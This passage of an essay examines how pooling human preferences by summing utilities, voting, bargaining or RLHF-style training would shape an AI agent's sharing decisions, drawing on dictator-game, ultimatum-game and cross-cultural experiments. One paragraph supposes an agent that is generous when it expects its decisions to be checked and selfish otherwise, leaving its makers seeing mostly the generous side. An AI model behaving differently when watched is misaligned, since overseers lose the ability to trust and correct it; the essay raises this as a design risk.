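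An AI that added up the same people's utilities would reject the proposal. The money cancels out, because the winners gain $400 and the losers lose $400. That leaves the winners' guilt, which totals 404β across all 60 of them, and the losers' envy, which totals 404α. With β at 0.29 and α at 0.43, total utility falls by about 291. If everyone were perfectly selfish, the total would not change and the AI would be indifferent. A little guilt or envy is therefore enough to make this AI reject the proposal, though even a lot of guilt would not change the result of the vote.

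Voting also ignores how much people care. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting*, describe an election in which 50 voters get a utility of 1 from option A and nothing from B, while the other 50 get 100 from B and nothing from A. The vote is tied, and if the tie-break picks A, the total utility is a hundredth of what B would have given.

In this case, a little concern for others solves the problem. In Flanigan and colleagues' model, voters put weight γ on the average utility of the whole population and 1 − γ on their own. The average is 0.5 for A and 50 for B, so A's supporters switch to B as soon as γ exceeds about 0.02. Flanigan and colleagues also prove that if every voter gives some weight to the average, there is a limit to how badly several common voting rules can do. For one of them, Copeland's rule, which picks the option that wins the most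 head-to-head contests, there is still a limit when up to half the voters give the average no weight.

Weak public spirit can stop people from voting for a small gain that costs others a great deal. This is encouraging, given how many people in the experiments would help a stranger if it cost them little enough. But it doesn't protect the 40 people who lose $10. Their money goes to the winners, so the average payoff doesn't change, and a winner who cares about the average still votes yes with any γ below 1. Even if half the money were lost on the way, so that each winner gained only $3.33 and the average fell by $2, a winner would need a γ above about 0.62 to vote no.

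### Bargaining from a starting point

Under unanimous bargaining, things stay as they are unless everyone agrees to a change. The 40 losers would refuse to hand over $10 each, so the transfer would fail.

When several changes would leave everyone better off, the standard way to choose among them is the Nash product, which multiplies each person's gain over the starting point. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) looks for cases where multiplying gives a different answer from adding. Suppose one option gives two people gains of 9 and 1, and another gives them 4 each. The first has the larger sum (10 against 8), but the second has the larger product (16 against 9). Multiplying favours even gains. It also doesn't require measuring everyone's utility on a common scale, because doubling one person's utility doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged.

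Generous people can end up with less money here too. Suppose a selfish person and a person with w = 0.4 bargain over $100, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. With an even split, each has a utility of 50, and the product is 2,500. If the selfish person takes everything, their utility is 100 and the generous person's is 40, because the generous person values the other's gain. The product is then 4,000, so an AI that maximised the Nash product of their full preferences would give the selfish person all the money. If it counted only the money each person received, it would split the $100 evenly.

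Bargaining also protects whatever distribution exists at the start. Suppose the 60 had already taken the money before anyone built the AI. Returning it would require their consent, and each of them would refuse unless their guilt exceeded 0.99. An AI that added up utilities would return the money, because that would raise the total by the same 291. Villagers excluded from the bargaining would be worse off than any of the 100, since they could not refuse anything.

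### What training on pooled ratings adds up

Today's chatbots are trained with an approximate form of voting. Their reward models rank responses roughly by Borda score, or how often each response is preferred to another. Recent work shows that several of the problems of voting carry over.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two prefer red to green and green to blue. Three prefer blue to red and red to green. Red wins 7 individual comparisons, blue wins 6 and green wins 2, so a chatbot trained on these ratings would lean towards red, although most people like blue best. Without green, blue would have beaten red by three to two. Including green changes the winner even though it is nobody's favourite, so whoever picks the responses for raters to compare has some control over the outcome. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social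 Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity to added options among the known faults that reward models inherit.

Ratings contain slightly more information than votes, because people who care only a little make less consistent choices. But *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that standard training still recovers a weighted average of people's utilities in which those with strong preferences count for less. Suppose 70% of raters prefer response A by 1 unit and 30% prefer B by 5 units. Under the usual logistic formula, the first group picks A 73% of the time and the second picks it less than 1% of the time. Overall, A wins 51% of comparisons and gets the higher reward. Adding up the utilities instead favors B, by 1.5 to 0.7.

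*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the reward model as the utility function of a "mythical user" who best explains everyone's comparisons. It compares the average utility that real users get with the best they could have had. If each person gives only one comparison, no method can rule out a shortfall, and the worst case grows as people more reliably pick the option they prefer. At a reliability of 10 on the paper's scale, even the best method can deliver as little as a fifth of the achievable utility, and RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad. Training normally also has to keep the chatbot close to its original behaviour. RLHF's worst case can then grow exponentially, while Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative based on head-to-head contests, stays near the best possible guarantee. Results on ordinary data may be much better than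 these worst cases.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) found that, under their assumptions, training a model on pooled ratings has the same effect on each person's welfare as picking a rater at random for every question and following that rater's choice. This differs from the Borda result because it describes sampling, while the Borda result describes maximising. A chatbot that sampled in proportion to the ratings would give response A 51% of the time, and one that maximised the reward would give it every time.

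They also fitted preferences for 2,387 people who had rated chatbot responses. Under both pooled ratings and a simple sum of utilities, some of these people ended up worse off than if the AI had chosen at random. A floor on each person's welfare could prevent this. The AI still maximises the sum, but gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor. Average welfare falls as the floor rises, mostly because protecting a small number of people greatly reduces other people's welfare.

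A floor of this kind protects only people whose preferences the developers have collected. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters usually judge whether a response is helpful or harmless, rather than saying what they want for themselves. Their ratings could therefore protect other people too, because a rater can mark a response as harmful to someone who never rated anything. But if most raters don't notice a kind of harm, such as a demeaning stereotype, pooling their judgments will train the model to treat it as harmless.

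## Hidden choices, the option to take, and higher stakes

Whether people's preferences are combined by adding them up, voting or bargaining, the result depends on how much people care about one another. Estimates of how much they care come mostly from people who knew they were in an experiment, could give money but not take it, and had fairly small sums to divide. An AI might act where nobody is watching, be able to take money as well as give it, and control far more of it. Experimenters have changed each of these conditions, and some of the changes made people look much less generous.

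### When nobody can see the choice

In most dictator games, the players are anonymous to each other, but the experimenter can see what each dictator does. Elizabeth Hoffman, Kevin McCabe and Vernon Smith suspected that some dictators gave money mainly to look good to the experimenter. In 1994, with Keith Shachat, they tried a double-blind procedure, in which the experimenters couldn't connect a choice to a person either. Each dictator took an envelope to a private spot. Most envelopes held ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of the same size. The dictator pocketed any ten of the twenty and left the rest for a stranger in another room. A few envelopes held only blank slips, so when one came back without money, the experimenters couldn't tell whether the dictator had kept any. About 64% of the dictators left nothing, and only 8% left $4 or more.

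In 1996 Hoffman, McCabe and Smith relaxed the procedure step by step, and dictators gave more as the experimenters came closer to knowing what each had done. EconPort's *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behaviors in Dictator Games*, a handbook entry on that work, attributes much of the behaviour to social distance, which is how far the procedure separates the players from the experimenter.

Later experiments support this only in part. Eckel and Grossman (1996), in *Altruism in Anonymous Dictator Games*, also used a double-blind procedure, and their dictators gave about 11% of the money to an anonymous student but 31% to the Red Cross. So people may still give quite a lot to a cause they think deserves it, even when nobody can identify them. Bolton, Katok and Zwick, in *Dictator game giving*, found no effect of hiding choices from the experimenter, and suspected that earlier results had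 varied so much because the written instructions differed. Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2012), in *Big Experimenter Is Watching You!*, changed only the anonymity and found no significant difference in the dictator game, the ultimatum game or a trust game.

In one version of Koch and Normann's (2005) game, even the recipients couldn't judge the dictators, because they didn't know where the money had come from or that they were part of an experiment. Dictators gave as much as in an ordinary double-blind game, which suggests that they had reasons of their own for giving, though those could still include wanting to think well of themselves.

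*Does Observability Affect Prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) combined 134 effects from studies of many kinds of helpful behaviour, with 788,164 participants. People behaved better when others could observe them, but the correlation was only 0.14, so observation accounted for about 2% of the variation in behaviour. Real observers had a larger effect than a mere feeling of being watched. In *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera*, experimenters filmed dictators in a shopping mall, with their permission, to show them on the internet. Offers were high compared with other experiments, and some people gave everything away, but others kept everything even though they were being filmed.

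All these dictators knew they were in an experiment. *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* describes a study in Las Vegas in which Winking and Mizer avoided this. An actor at a bus stop turned away to take a phone call. A second actor hurried up to the person waiting there, said he was late for a ride to the airport, and offered them his last $20 in casino chips. With some people, he added that they could split the chips with the man on the phone. None of the 60 people gave that man a single chip. If 5% of people would share in this situation, the chance that none of the 60 would share is slightly under one in twenty.

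Winking and Mizer concluded, in the abstract that Decision Science News reprinted, that experiments might substantially inflate how often people behave generously. But the bus stop differed from a laboratory in other ways. A laboratory recipient has signed up for the same session as the dictator, and the experimenter has identified them as someone who might get money. The man on the phone just happened to be there, and sharing with him meant starting an odd conversation with a stranger. The result is therefore strong evidence that people don't split windfalls with bystanders, but weaker evidence that people who give in laboratories do so for show.

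Ruth's sleeping passenger falls in between. The passenger can't watch the agent choose but, unlike the man at the bus stop, has a claim to the money.

### When dictators can also take

*On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) paired students at the University of Maryland and gave each student $5. One student in each pair, the dictator, got another $5 that they could share. In some versions, the dictator could also take money from the other student. In the last version, both students had earned their money by handling mail for a charity for half an hour.

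| What the dictator could do | Number of dictators | Share who gave something | Average result for the other student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | Gained $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | Gained $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | Lost $2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, after both had earned their money | 47 | 6% | Lost $1.00 |

According to the Fehr-Schmidt formula, the option to take should not stop anyone from giving. Giving requires guilt above 0.5, and someone with that much guilt would not want to get further ahead by taking. Under the formula, the results of the first version imply that about 71% of these students had guilt above 0.5, while the results of the third imply that only 10% did. The students came from the same campus, and List assigned them to their roles at random.

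Boltzmann rationality, the usual way of allowing for errors, doesn't solve the problem. Under it, adding an option leaves the ratio between the probabilities of the existing options unchanged. When students could only give, 17 gave and 7 did not. When they could also take $1, 16 gave, while List's averages imply that about 10 took the dollar and about 20 left the money as it was. Much of the fall in giving therefore came from a larger share of students doing nothing, which the first group could also have done. The groups are small, but an AI developer who fitted a utility function to either one would have mispredicted the other.

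Nicholas Bardsley had found the same effect slightly earlier, in an experiment where dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two. In *Dictator Game Giving: Altruism or Artefact?* (2008), he argues that giving may be a product of the experiment itself, because people who only have to decide how much to give may conclude that they are there to give something.

One possible explanation is that dictators are unsure whose money it is, and see the option to take money as a hint that it is theirs. Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues tested this in *Give and Take in Dictator Games* (2012) with Danish adults aged 21 to 84, who took part anonymously online. Adding the option to take cut the share who gave from 74% to 34%. When both players had first earned the same amount for the same work, so that neither had a better claim to the money, the share still fell from 71% to 36%. The effect was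 similar in size for men and women, and across all the age and education levels the researchers compared.

Engel's meta-analysis found that the option to take had no significant effect. In *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, Zhang and Ortmann (2013) corrected the coding and found that the option reduced giving by an amount that was both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

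*Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out* (Abraham and Krcal, 2026) offers a clue to why fewer dictators give when they can also take. Czech students playing as dictators guessed what recipients expected of them. When they could only give, they thought recipients expected a gift of about one euro on average. When they could also take, they thought recipients expected to lose about 70 cents. Among dictators whose recipients were assigned to the game at random, the share who gave fell from 64% to 42% when taking was allowed. When recipients had chosen to enter the game, the share fell less, from 50% to 43%. But each group had only 33 to 38 dictators, so the difference between those two falls could easily be due to chance.

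Many people seem to dislike the act of taking, apart from its effect on anyone's final total, and others may enjoy the act of giving. Flage found that dictators are more generous in games where they can only take from the recipient than in games where they can only give. Korenok, Millner and Razzolini (2011) varied how much money recipients already had, which let them separate concern for the recipient's final total from pleasure in giving. Concern for final totals alone could account for the choices of 40% of dictators, and adding pleasure in giving raised this to 66%.

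People give less and take less when the money has been earned. In List's last version, hardly anyone gave, but only 13 of the 47 dictators took anything, and 66% neither gave nor took. They seem to have treated the money as belonging to whoever had earned it. Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren (2002), in *Hardnose the Dictator*, let dictators earn $10 or $40 in a quiz and then hid their choices from the experimenters. About 95% kept everything. If Ruth's agent were handling her wages instead of a credit she shared with someone else, these results would predict much less generosity, and less stealing than in the version with unearned money.

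### When more money is at stake

People who turn down $2 out of $10 in the ultimatum game might not turn down $2,000 out of $10,000. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) tested this in villages in northeast India, where a research budget could cover stakes that were large relative to local wages. The sums were 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 rupees. A day's wages were around 100 rupees, so the largest sum was worth about 200 days' work. Low offers are normally too rare to study how people respond to them, so the instructions encouraged proposers to offer little.

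Responders were less likely to reject a given percentage of the sum when the stakes were high. In *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), responders refused only one offer in 24 at the highest stakes. They refused less often because they had more to lose. Turning down a tenth of 20 rupees costs the responder 2 rupees, while turning down a tenth of 20,000 costs 20 days' wages. The power to refuse protects people only if they are willing to use it, and using it becomes more expensive as the sum grows. An AI that learned from small bargains to expect refusals might offer more than it needed to in a large one, but an AI that learned from large bargains would find that it could safely offer people very little.

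Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, combined 31 comparisons between smaller and larger sums, all using real money, with data from 3,233 participants. In the ultimatum game, the size of the sum made almost no difference to the share that proposers offered. In the dictator game, people gave a slightly smaller share of larger sums, by 0.14 standard deviations on average, and the difference tended to be greater in studies where the sums were further apart. But the larger sum in the typical dictator study was only $20.

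*Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* (Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues, 2021) tested much higher stakes. Spanish students decided how much of a lottery prize they would give to charity if they won it, without knowing their chances of winning. They pledged 48% of a €5 prize, 26% of a €100 prize and 22% of a €1,000 prize. The share of students who gave more than half fell from 37% to 4%, and almost nobody gave away the whole €1,000. The average pledge at €1,000 was still about €220, around a fifth of a month's pay for someone their age. The share who gave nothing was about the same at €1,000 as at €5, so higher stakes mostly made very large gifts rarer. The recipient was a charity and the prize was uncertain, so the students might have been less generous to a stranger with money they already had.

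In *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?*, Dwyer and colleagues report a more encouraging result. Two wealthy donors gave 200 people in seven countries $10,000 each. On average, the recipients spent over $6,400 on purchases that benefited others, including almost $1,700 in donations to charity. The researchers asked half of the recipients to post their spending on Twitter and the other half to keep it private, and both groups were about equally generous.

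These people are not a random sample. Big Think reports that the team recruited them through TED, the conference organisation, with an offer of a "mystery" experiment, and that they had to spend everything within three months. My Modern Met's *Scientists Gave People $10,000 To Study How Generous They Would Be* adds that they couldn't save or invest the money. Spending on others also includes spending on family and friends, which differs from giving to an unknown passenger. Even the private group had to tell the researchers what they had bought.

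Higher stakes can also make people more honest. For *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues had research assistants hand in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at the front desks of hotels, banks, museums and other institutions in 40 countries. The wallets were clear cases, so employees could see the contents, including business cards with the owner's email address. Return rates varied widely between countries, but on average employees contacted the owner about 40% of the time when the wallet held no money and 51% when it held about $13. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets holding about $94. The rate in those countries was 46% with no money, 61% with about $13 and 72% with about $94.

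Cohn and colleagues partly attribute this to concern for the owner. In those three countries, employees were also more likely to return a wallet if it contained a key, which was useless to them but valuable to the owner. But the main deterrent to keeping a wallet seems to be that people would have to think of themselves as thieves, and keeping $94 feels more like theft than keeping a wallet with no money in it. Nobody would call a dictator who keeps the whole sum a thief, so higher stakes don't create the same pressure to give. An AI that learned from what people do with lost wallets might therefore become more scrupulous about property as the sums grew, but no more willing to share.

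### What the games measure

Economists originally took giving in these games as a measure of the weight people put on others. Steven Levitt and John List challenged this in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* (2007). In their framework, a person's utility has two parts:

U = W(own money) + M(effect on others, social norms, scrutiny)

W is what the person gets out of the money. M is the moral cost or benefit of the choice, which depends on how much the choice hurts or helps others, what people think is acceptable in that situation, and how closely anyone is watching. A gift in an experiment reflects both W and M. The same person could give money in a laboratory and keep it at a bus stop while caring just as much about strangers, because the norms and scrutiny are different.

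List argues that the taking experiments fit this account. When people can only give, keeping everything is the most selfish thing they can do. Once they can also take, keeping everything looks moderate, and they can feel decent while giving nothing. The Czech dictators' guesses about what recipients expected also fit this account.

But people may follow a norm partly because they care about those it protects, and giving does respond to how much good it does. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) had students divide money between themselves and someone else at many exchange rates. About 98% made choices that were consistent, or very nearly consistent, with maximising some stable utility function. In *Moral Distance and Moral Motivations in Dictator Games*, Aguiar, Brañas-Garza and Miller (2007) asked people why they had given money to poor people in developing countries,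 and most referred to the consequences. These are self-reports, but it would be strange if none were true.

The psychologist Daniel Batson suspected that many people want to appear moral without making the sacrifices that morality requires. In experiments he and his colleagues published in 1997, participants assigned one task to themselves and another to a stranger. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets and the other was dull. The experimenters provided a coin and mentioned that most people thought flipping it was the fairest way to decide. Of the ten people who flipped it in one study, nine gave themselves the better task. The chance of a fair coin favouring at least nine of ten people is about 1%, so some of them must have ignored or reinterpreted the result. In a 1999 follow-up, people who flipped the coin in front of a mirror assigned the tasks about evenly.

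These groups were very small, but other evidence also suggests that people care about their image. Some people even avoid learning how their choices affect others. In *Moral Licensing*, Hong, Tirole and Zhang argue that good behaviour in public leads to more selfishness in private, because people feel they have already shown that they are good. If that is right, a developer can't learn how people behave in private by watching them in public and assuming they are slightly less generous when unobserved. But the $10,000 gifts are hard to explain as attempts to impress people on Twitter, because those who kept their spending private were just as generous.

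Others think that many players don't understand the games. In Burton-Chellew and West's *Prosocial Preferences Do Not Explain Human Cooperation in Public-Goods Games* (2013), people who didn't know that their contributions benefited others contributed about as much as people who did. When the researchers made the benefits to others more obvious, contributions went down. In a 2016 study with El Mouden, they found that many people playing with computers still matched what the computers contributed. No human being gained anything from those contributions, so they shouldn't be treated as a sign of kindness.

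Earlier work suggests that confusion explains only some of the cooperation in public goods games. Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, estimated that about half of the people who cooperated were confused, while the other half understood that they could earn more by keeping their money and cooperated anyway. The dictator game is much simpler, and someone who gives away $3 of their $10 is unlikely to think that this will make them richer. So confusion is a serious worry for an AI developer who estimates people's concern for others from public goods games, but a smaller one for a developer who uses dictator games.

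The games may not predict what people do elsewhere. Gurven and Winking, in *Collective Action in Action*, compared games with daily life among the Tsimane, who farm and forage in lowland Bolivia. People's giving in the games had no robust correlation with how they shared food, took part in communal work or contributed to a feast. Colin Camerer, in a published reply to Levitt and List, argued that laboratory results carry over well when the experiment closely matches the situation outside. That is a good defence of experiments, but it doesn't help an AI developer much, because a general-purpose AI will face many situations that no experiment closely matches.

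Each of these accounts probably explains some of the giving. Confusion can't explain why people give more to the Red Cross than to a fellow student, and a fixed weight on others can't explain why giving falls when people gain an option to take. The most plausible reading is that most people care somewhat about strangers, but that how much they act on this concern depends heavily on the situation. Estimates of guilt therefore depend partly on the experiment that produced them.

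### What an AI would learn from each version

Suppose Ruth's agent can move credit out of the other passenger's account as well as into it, and its makers train it to copy the average choice from one of List's games. Over 1,000 decisions for the same sums, an agent trained on the give-only game would give strangers $1,330, while one trained on the game that allowed taking up to $5 would take $2,480 from them. Both agents would be copying the average choice of Maryland students. Makers with only the give-only data would have no evidence about what people do when they can take, and a routine software update might later give their agent that power.

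The makers also have to choose between data from people who were being watched and data from people who weren't. An agent that copied the 60 people at the bus stops would never share anything, while one that copied the filmed shoppers would share a lot. People hold each other to standards for good reasons, so a choice they would defend in public may be closer to what they would want from an AI that acts on everyone, even if they would choose differently in private. This fits Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view that an AI should follow norms that the people affected could agree on. But makers who favour the watched choices are deliberately selecting the kinder part of people's behaviour.

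A more accurate model could make matters worse. Suppose the makers notice that people give more when someone is watching, and include scrutiny as a variable, as Levitt and List do. The model would then predict people better, but an agent that maximised it would be generous when it expected someone to check its decisions and selfish when it didn't. Its makers would mostly see the generous side, since they would be the ones checking. They could prevent this by fixing the variable so that the agent always acted as if someone were watching, which would make it less typical than the people it learned from but more trustworthy.

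The number of decisions also matters. Bolton and colleagues found that dictators based their giving on the money available in the whole session, not in each game. A person who gives away $3 in a single experiment may have decided that $3 is enough for the day. An AI that makes a million decisions could give the same percentage every time, which would be far more generous than the person ever meant to be. Or it could decide after its first few gifts that it had given enough. Its makers can't tell from a person's choices in a single game which of these the person would want.

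The results can't be reliably extended to the sums an AI might one day control. Larney and colleagues fitted a line to the dictator game studies, in which the effect of stakes grows by about 0.24 standard deviations with each tenfold increase in the ratio between the larger and smaller sums. For sums a hundred times apart, this implies a moderate fall in the share people give. Between $10 and $10 billion, it implies a fall of more than two standard deviations, which would put the average gift below zero, an impossible result in a game where people can't take money. The effect must therefore stop growing at this rate at some point, but nobody has tested where.

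The largest sums in these experiments were around $10,000 in dollar terms and, relative to local wages, about 200 days' pay in the Indian villages. The people who received $10,000 knew researchers were following how they used it. The double-blind dictators who had earned their money had at most $40 to divide. No experiment has recorded what people do when they have billions of dollars to divide and nobody can check, so the makers of an AI in that position would have to decide for themselves how much it should leave for other people.

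## How sharing differs between societies

Most of the people in these experiments were students or lived in rich countries. *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) recounts how Henrich ran the ultimatum game in 1996 with the Machiguenga, who farm forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon. They offered far less than students did. Until then, the results had looked like facts about human nature, because students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem, Tokyo and Yogyakarta played in similar ways.

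### Fifteen small-scale societies

To find out whether the Machiguenga were an exception, twelve field researchers ran the game in fifteen small-scale societies on four continents and in New Guinea. These societies live mainly by foraging, herding or small-scale farming. In all, 564 pairs played once, anonymously, for at least a day's local wages.

Average offers ranged from about 26% to 58% of the money, while student averages usually fall between 40% and 45%. *In Search of Homo Economicus*, the first report on the project, concluded that the model of purely selfish players failed in every society. But in about half of them, responders behaved as if they cared only about money. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers they received, although almost half were for 30% or less. The Hadza, who forage in Tanzania, refused 9 of the 21 offers of 20% or less.

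Among the Machiguenga, the most common offer was 15%, and responders refused only one of the 21 offers. Henrich ran the same game with graduate students in Los Angeles, who offered 48% on average. Machiguenga families support themselves and share and trade little with anyone else. Until recently they didn't use personal names, presumably because they seldom needed to refer to people outside their family. A small offer from an unknown person apparently broke no rule they recognised.

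The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, who forage and keep small gardens, offered 43% and 38% on average. Some offered more than half, and responders refused offers above half about as often as offers below it. In these villages, anyone who accepts a gift is strongly obliged to repay it, perhaps at an inconvenient time or by supporting the giver in a political dispute. Until they repay it, they rank below the giver. People therefore often turn down very large gifts, especially ones they didn't ask for. An AI built on the assumption that bigger gifts are always kinder would put people there in its owner's debt.

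Other groups' offers also seemed to reflect how they shared food in daily life. In Lamalera, Indonesia, where whaling crews divide each catch by fixed rules, 63% of proposers split the money equally and most of the rest offered more than half. The Aché of Paraguay, whose hunters give up their own share of the meat they bring home, mostly offered 40% or 50%. The Hadza share meat too, but they complain about it, and hunters sometimes wait until dark to sneak meat into camp. Their offers averaged 33%.

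### The link with trade and cooperation

Henrich and colleagues tried to explain the differences with two rankings. One was how much a society's economy depends on cooperation with people outside the immediate family. The other combined rankings of how often people buy and sell, how large their settlements are and how complex their politics is. For several of these rankings, the field researchers stood in a line and swapped places until everyone agreed on the order.

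The two rankings together explained 47% of the variation in average offers between societies. Societies one standard deviation higher on either ranking tended to have average offers about half a standard deviation higher. The ranking method was subjective, though, and with only fifteen societies the researchers couldn't tell whether trade makes people fairer or fairness makes trade easier.

The link with markets also mostly disappeared within societies. Tsimane villages near the market town offered no more than remote ones, and in six of the seven groups with data on wage work, people who worked for wages offered no more than their neighbours. This suggests that members of a community learn a common norm, whether or not they trade much themselves. Communities with different norms can live close together. In one Ecuadorian village, Achuar proposers offered 43% on average and Quichua proposers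 25%, even though the two groups intermarry and the researchers paired players at random.

Some of these offers may reflect fear of refusal more than kindness. In most groups, the average offer was higher than the one that would have earned proposers the most money, given what responders actually refused. But proposers didn't know what responders would refuse, and Henrich and colleagues found that enough pessimism about refusals could explain most of the gap. The dictator game removes that fear, but in the first round the researchers ran it in only three of the societies.

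### Markets, religion and community size

*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, 2010) reports a second round, with 2,148 people in fifteen populations, ten of them new. The researchers ran the dictator game in all fifteen. They also replaced the ranking of market involvement with a measurement, the percentage of a household's calories that it buys instead of growing, hunting or fishing. The average ranged from zero among the Hadza to 100% in Accra, Ghana, and in a community in Missouri.

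Societies' average gifts ranged from 26% to 47%. The percentage of calories bought accounted for 52% of the variation between these averages, and each additional 20 percentage points went with a gift about 3.4 points larger. A model with nine variables, including this one, explained only 10% of the variation in what individuals gave.

Christians and Muslims gave about 6 points more than people who followed a local religion or none. But 89% of the sample was Christian or Muslim, and the others were concentrated in a few places. The difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for continent, and Henrich calls any conclusion about religion tentative.

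People in larger communities punished low offers more. Responders in the ultimatum game said in advance which offers they would refuse. In a third game, an onlooker could pay to take money from a dictator who had given too little. Suppose Anna gives Ben $10 of her $100, and Clara, the onlooker, has $50. Clara can pay $10 to take $30 from Anna, which leaves Anna with $60 and Clara with $40. According to the fitted model, the most common choice in a community of 50 people is to punish no offer, and in a community of 5,000 it is to punish any offer below half. An AI that bargained for a villager and copied the neighbours would accept almost any offer, while one that copied people in a town would refuse anything below half.

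Henrich's explanation is that gossip and reputation can keep people fair in a small community, but in a large one strangers have to be willing to punish each other. Punishment doesn't always promote fairness, though, since players in some cities also punish people for being generous.

These results don't show that people who live by hunting and gardening are less kind. A member of the research team explains in Evonomics that the games measure norms for brief cash dealings with strangers, and reveal little about generosity to family or loyalty to friends. On this view, someone who gives a stranger little is favouring relatives and neighbours. The money a Hadza player keeps in the dictator game may well feed other people in the camp.

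### Do people in poorer countries give more?

Engel's meta-analysis found the opposite pattern. Across his dictator games, people gave more in less developed countries, and the relationship was strong.

A later meta-analysis, *Social preferences across different populations*, examines the conflict using 144 results from dictator games and 96 from ultimatum games, all run under similar rules. Its results agree with Engel's. The predicted gift in the dictator game fell from 36% of the money at the lowest level of economic development to 21% at the highest. Offers in the ultimatum game fell only from 42% to 38%, so people in rich countries seem to offer much more when the other player can refuse.

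Part of this difference comes from where researchers ran their experiments. In rich countries they mostly used laboratories, and nearly all the laboratory studies used students. In poor countries they more often worked in villages and towns. Dictators in laboratories gave about 6 percentage points less, and adjusting for this reduced the predicted gap between the poorest and richest countries from 16 points to about 10. The meta-analysis includes too few laboratory experiments in poor countries to fully separate the effect of development from the effect of using students.

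Whether a society looks more generous than Americans can depend on whether the Americans are students or other adults. In the first round of field experiments, the average gift was 31% among the Orma, who herd livestock in Kenya, 32% among the Tsimane and 20% among the Hadza. Student averages are usually between 20% and 30%, so the Orma and Tsimane look slightly more generous than students. But Henrich and colleagues note that adults outside universities in industrialised societies give 40% to 50% on average, more than any of the three groups.

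The two sides also measure development differently. A meta-analysis normally gives every experiment in a country the same score. In the second round, the four Kenyan populations bought between 28% and 72% of their calories, so a single score for Kenya would hide most of the difference Henrich was studying. Giving may rise as villages become more involved in markets while students in rich countries still give little. The evidence doesn't show whether richer countries as a whole are more or less generous, so an AI developer shouldn't assume either.

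Students from rich countries are a poor guide to how people share in other societies, and they also give less than other adults in their own countries. Engel's figures come mainly from students, so an agent that copied his average might be stingier than most of the travellers it worked for. Student samples also make keeping everything look like the normal choice, though few or none of the Orma, Hadza and Tsimane dictators did so.

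### Differences between countries and within them

A better way to compare countries is to draw a representative sample from each. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, did this with about 80,000 people in 76 countries that together have about 90% of the world's population. Their Global Preference Survey was part of a 2012 Gallup poll and covered about 1,000 people in a typical country.

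The survey measured altruism with two questions. Interviewers asked people how much they would donate to a good cause if they unexpectedly received €1,000, or a comparable amount in local money. They also asked people to rate, on an 11-point scale, how willing they were to give to good causes without expecting anything in return. The researchers gave the first answer 63.5% of the weight and the second 36.5%, because this combination best predicted choices in experiments with real money.

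Nobody gave anything away in the survey, and people in different countries may understand "good causes" differently. In almost every country, though, people who scored higher on its measures of social preferences were more likely to donate, volunteer and help strangers. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence about how people compare with one another, but weaker evidence about how much any of them would give a stranger.

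Average altruism differed significantly between 80% of pairs of countries. It was highest in the United States, Canada and Australia as a group, at 0.26 standard deviations above the world average, and lowest in Eastern Europe, at 0.22 below. South and East Asia, North Africa and the Middle East were above average, while Western Europe was slightly below it and sub-Saharan Africa further below. These regional averages don't follow wealth in any simple way.

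Yet only 12.3% of the variation in altruism was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. Some of the variation within countries is error, since people don't answer the same way every time. If about half of the variation in answers reflects lasting differences between people, which is typical of such questions, the share between countries rises to roughly a quarter. Falk and colleagues are confident that this share is no more than half. In the ultimatum games in small-scale societies, group membership explained a similar share of the variation in individual offers, about 12%.

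The regional averages are therefore weak predictors of any one person's altruism. If altruism scores follow a bell curve, a random person from Eastern Europe would score higher than a random person from the United States, Canada or Australia about 36% of the time. A developer who collected data in only one country would still find most of the world's range of attitudes, but in the wrong proportions. Those proportions would greatly affect an AI that copies the average or follows a majority.

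### Pooling two societies

Suppose the makers of Ruth's agent collect people's choices in the dictator game from two societies. People in Upriver mostly grow their own food and give a stranger 26% on average. People in Harbour buy all of theirs and give 47%. These are the lowest and highest averages from Henrich's second round. Harbour has nine million people and Upriver has one million. The agent has $100 to split and copies the average.

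| Whose choices the agent copies | Stranger gets | Owner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Upriver only | $26.00 | $74.00 |
| Harbour only | $47.00 | $53.00 |
| Both, weighted by population | $44.90 | $55.10 |
| Both, each society weighted equally | $36.50 | $63.50 |

Weighting by population gives almost the same result as using Harbour alone. A traveller from Upriver would give away $18.90 more than people there normally do, and might have spent that money on a sister's medicine or a neighbour's roof. The traveller's relatives could fairly call the agent unkind, because it took money from people who depend on one another and gave it to a stranger. If the agent copied the most common choice instead of the average, Upriver would probably have no influence.

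Weighting the societies equally would give people in Harbour reason to complain instead. A stranger there would get $10.50 less than people in Harbour normally give, and might object that the agent had learned how to treat strangers from people who don't care about them. Each person in Upriver would also have nine times as much influence as each person in Harbour, which is hard to defend to Harbour's nine million people.

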